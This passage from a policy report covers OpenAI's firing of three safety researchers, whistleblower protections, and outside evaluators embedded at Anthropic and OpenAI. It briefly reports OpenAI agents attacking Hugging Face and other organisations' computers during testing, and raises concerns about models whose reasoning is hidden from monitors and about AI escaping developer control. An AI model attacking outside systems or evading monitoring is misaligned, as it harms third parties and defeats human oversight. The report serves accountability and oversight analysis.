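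On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked Wang, Korbak and Balesni to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal chats to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned all three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

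OpenAI did not at first name the three people it dismissed, and said only that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". After journalists identified them, Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said he would send the company a demand for transparency, according to Common Dreams.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers keep talking openly with outside safety experts. They also asked for written rules on how employees may work with such experts. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that they feared the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

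OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a note reproduced in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not describe the breach. They said they had never fired anyone for raising concerns, and agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, had to commit to keeping models monitorable.

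### What each side claims

| Question | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI fire them? | They broke clear policies on sensitive information. | Korbak and Balesni believe it was because of their safety work. All three say they never got a written explanation of what they had mishandled. |
| Was their contact with outsiders allowed? | They acted outside established procedures. | Korbak says talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he had permission and removed sensitive details. |
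| Did Signal matter? | OpenAI had not approved it, but it was not the only reason. | Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. |
| What about the executive's email? | The company had no problem with Wang's access itself. | Wang says OpenAI told her this was the reason. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. |
| Did they leak to The Information? | Balesni says investigators suspected Greenblatt of the leak. | All three deny sharing secrets with anyone outside, and Greenblatt denies being the source. |

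Neither side disputes the date of the dismissals, Korbak's role in the METR investigation or his use of Signal. Nobody outside the company knows what information OpenAI thinks the researchers mishandled, or who spoke to The Information. It's unclear whether any of the three will bring a legal claim.

OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing a secret or inviting a lawsuit. That would explain its public silence, but not why it gave the researchers nothing in writing, if their account is right. OpenAI did express support for the letter's requests, but as Mowshowitz pointed out, it would have done so whether or not it meant it.

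Some evidence favours the company. More than a thousand people at frontier companies signed the July letter, and criticism was common inside OpenAI. Korbak himself had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and glad to be allowed to say so. If the company had wanted to punish criticism alone, it could have fired many other people. But these three were unusually close to the outside groups examining its conduct, so dismissing them could discourage such contact even if OpenAI had a good reason to do so.

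California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' attacks on other organisations' computers, not over the dismissals. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of obstructing its inquiries, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Pravda.ru's *California sues OpenAI over alleged loss of control* (2026) adds that the state accuses OpenAI in its complaint of discouraging staff from raising safety concerns. Pravda.ru is a weak source, so the claim needs checking against the complaint. If it is there, the state may get documents about how OpenAI treats its critics, and a court might eventually see more of the evidence than the public has.

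### When a conversation becomes a leak

An employee can remove every secret from a document and still reveal something by sending it. For example, a researcher at a company that is privately considering a model that does most of its reasoning unseen might ask an outside expert how a regulator could supervise such a model. The question contains no code or design, but the expert might guess why someone at that company is asking. If the researcher doesn't ask, the company's policy advice will come only from people who share its information and its interests.

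The problem is worse for research on rules for the whole industry. Balesni was working on a commitment that several companies would have to accept, and he could hardly test whether it would work without talking to people outside OpenAI. But OpenAI had a legitimate reason to stop competitors from finding out which designs it was trying.

Clear rules would help both sides. A company could list the subjects staff may not discuss, name the outside experts they may consult, and provide a channel for doing so. If a researcher is unsure about a document, someone with authority could approve it in writing. OpenAI already had some version of this, since Balesni says it authorised his contact with Greenblatt. The researchers wanted rules clear enough that, in their words, "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

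Anthropic has gone further with METR. It told employees to share information with METR's staff but excluded certain categories, including model architectures, because of the high risk of leaks. An Anthropic employee can therefore tell more easily what is safe to discuss. But the exclusions cover the subject that worried the three at OpenAI, so an Anthropic researcher who feared that a new architecture would be impossible to monitor could not explain the details to METR.

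Companies must also decide whether managers may know about these conversations. If employees must use official channels, the company can investigate a leak without searching anyone's phone. But some people will not report a problem where their manager can read the message. METR has proposed that developers let outside evaluators interview staff in private, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. That exception seems sensible because evaluators, unlike journalists, can agree in advance to protect trade secrets.

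### What the law protects

Employers in California can usually fire someone without giving a reason, so employees who speak out need a law that forbids firing them for it. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has given some of them this protection since January 2026. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, at companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

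Under SB 53, these employees may report violations of the Act, as well as a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a "catastrophic risk". That means a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

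An employee who sues must first show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. If one of the three researchers met the first requirement, OpenAI could no longer rely on the phrase "breach of trust" and would have to show a court what happened.

Their warnings to managers about losing the ability to monitor AI agents might qualify for protection under SB 53, if they reasonably believed the danger met the law's definition. Their conversations with METR and Greenblatt probably would not, because the law does not list independent experts among the people staff can report to. The "Right to Warn" letter had asked for protection for reports to such experts.

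Other rules cover more people, but mostly for reports of lawbreaking:

| Law | Who it covers | Which disclosures | Remedy | If no law has been broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff responsible for critical safety risks at frontier developers | Catastrophic dangers and violations of the Act, reported to officials or inside the company | Court orders to stop retaliation, and lawyers' fees for a successful plaintiff | Covered only if the danger is catastrophic and the researcher's job qualifies |
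| California's general whistleblower statute | Employees in any industry | Suspected violations of law, reported to officials or inside the company | Damages and other relief through the courts | Not covered |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants, among others | Breaches of the AI Act, reported inside the company or to authorities, and in some cases to the public | Protection from retaliation and compensation, under each country's law | Usually not covered, though conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule can count as a breach |
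| Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, security lapses, and failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers from AI | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | Covered if the danger is to public safety, public health or national security |

The EU's rules are the most useful for someone who wants to go public. A worker can do so after reporting to the authorities and getting no appropriate response in time, or immediately if there is an imminent danger to the public. If the worker shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must justify its action. But a researcher at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco might struggle to use a European country's employment law against an American employer. The EU's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models covers more than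 breaches of law. It lists not retaliating against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks as one sign of a healthy company culture, but this gives workers no grounds to sue.

The American bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill part of the gap. An employee could report that a company had failed to respond to a serious danger, even if no law required a response. The employee would complain to the Department of Labor first and could go to federal court if the department took too long. A company could not use an employment contract to make staff give up these rights.

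None of these laws is designed for the most ordinary dispute in policy research. Suppose a manager at OpenAI holds back an economist's study of displaced junior staff until after a vote in Congress. The manager has probably broken no law, and nobody faces a catastrophic danger. If the economist is fired for sending the draft to a legislator, SB 53 and the EU's directive would offer little help. The proposed American law might not help either, unless a court accepted widespread unemployment as a danger to public health, which seems unlikely.

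A researcher who studies how governments could detect runaway AI agents would have a better case, particularly under the American bill. But SB 53 and the bill protect reports to the authorities or inside the company, not the publication of a paper. A company that wants its policy researchers to speak freely would have to guarantee that right in their contracts.

### Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators

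On 12 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company bring in embedded evaluators, who are outside specialists with continuing access inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must make models more capable at a slower pace so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

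Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its competitors did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian countries. As quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted evaluators to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether companies follow the practices they claim to follow. The evaluators would also report incidents and examine how companies train their models.

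Altman replied on X that employee-like access was a good idea and that OpenAI would provide it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a promise of outside audits or evaluations. The dismissals came within days, and the researchers worried that OpenAI would use them as an excuse to withdraw from its commitment.

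### What Anthropic gave METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's staff had started work. Six of them have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architectures.

Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can challenge the redactions publicly without revealing what the company removed. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

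METR's terms are the best of three levels. At the lowest level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is working at this level, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a company risk report. At the middle level, evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially. But Anthropic still chooses the evaluators and decides their level of access. An evaluator at the lowest level that hopes to move up has a reason to avoid annoying the company. In November, Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A law that fixed the terms of access would reduce the company's discretion and also bind competitors that never made the promise.

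### What OpenAI has delivered

OpenAI had tried a version of this before Altman's pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test its system for monitoring AI agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

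The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November are better in this respect, but they vary a good deal. Apollo Research has a team of six at the company for four months, whereas Transluce, another nonprofit research lab, agreed to a six-week pilot starting in early December. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, and test its monitoring again. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

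Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the limits of its access, which Transluce says is not "employee-like". Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their raw chains of thought. They can ask for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refuses. OpenAI must approve each staff member and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment and keeps editorial control, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

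The restriction on internal models is perhaps the most serious. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, and the public would especially want an outside opinion on systems like those. Transluce can include such findings in the unredacted report it gives to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and take disputes directly to the committee. So the directors could learn about a problem even if managers preferred otherwise, but legislators and the public would have to rely on the directors to act.

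Boise State Public Radio reported that Korbak called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. In *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mother Jones objected to OpenAI's control over what the assessors examine and whom they can speak to. OpenAI fired Korbak, and the magazine's parent organisation has sued the company, but Transluce's own description supports both critics on access. OpenAI says this is only a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access for a second assessment in early 2027.

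The rules for talking to staff may do the most to limit what evaluators learn about problems inside the company. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who thinks managers are ignoring a danger will probably mind this, especially after seeing what happened to Korbak. He says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties at all.

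None of the announced assessments is about jobs, legislation or who should control powerful AI, but policy researchers could use the better assessments' terms as a model. For example, an outside economist with the same rights that METR has at Anthropic could study company records, publish an unwelcome result and tell readers what the company had removed.

### The record on the seven conditions

| Condition | The dismissed OpenAI researchers | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
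|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | They worked for OpenAI's managers. | Its staff answer to METR. | Its staff answer to Transluce, but OpenAI approves each one. |
| Power to stop publication | OpenAI controlled what they could share, under rules they found unclear. | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions. | OpenAI can seek redactions, and bars results on internal-only models. |
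| Security of money | OpenAI paid them until it fired them. | Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially. | Transluce takes no fee. OpenAI covers computing costs. |
| Access to data | Strong, as employees. | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff, with some exclusions. | Selected models and records. OpenAI decides on further requests. |
| Route to decisions | Balesni says he took his proposal to a board member and an executive. | METR publishes its assessments. Anthropic need not follow them. | The full report goes to a committee of the Foundation's board. |
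| Separation from lobbying | No public dispute about this. | METR is a separate organisation. | Transluce is a separate organisation. |
| Protection of staff | Weak. SB 53 may cover some internal warnings, but probably not talks with outside experts. | Anthropic can't fire them, but chooses which evaluators to admit. | OpenAI can't fire them, but can refuse to have them on site. |
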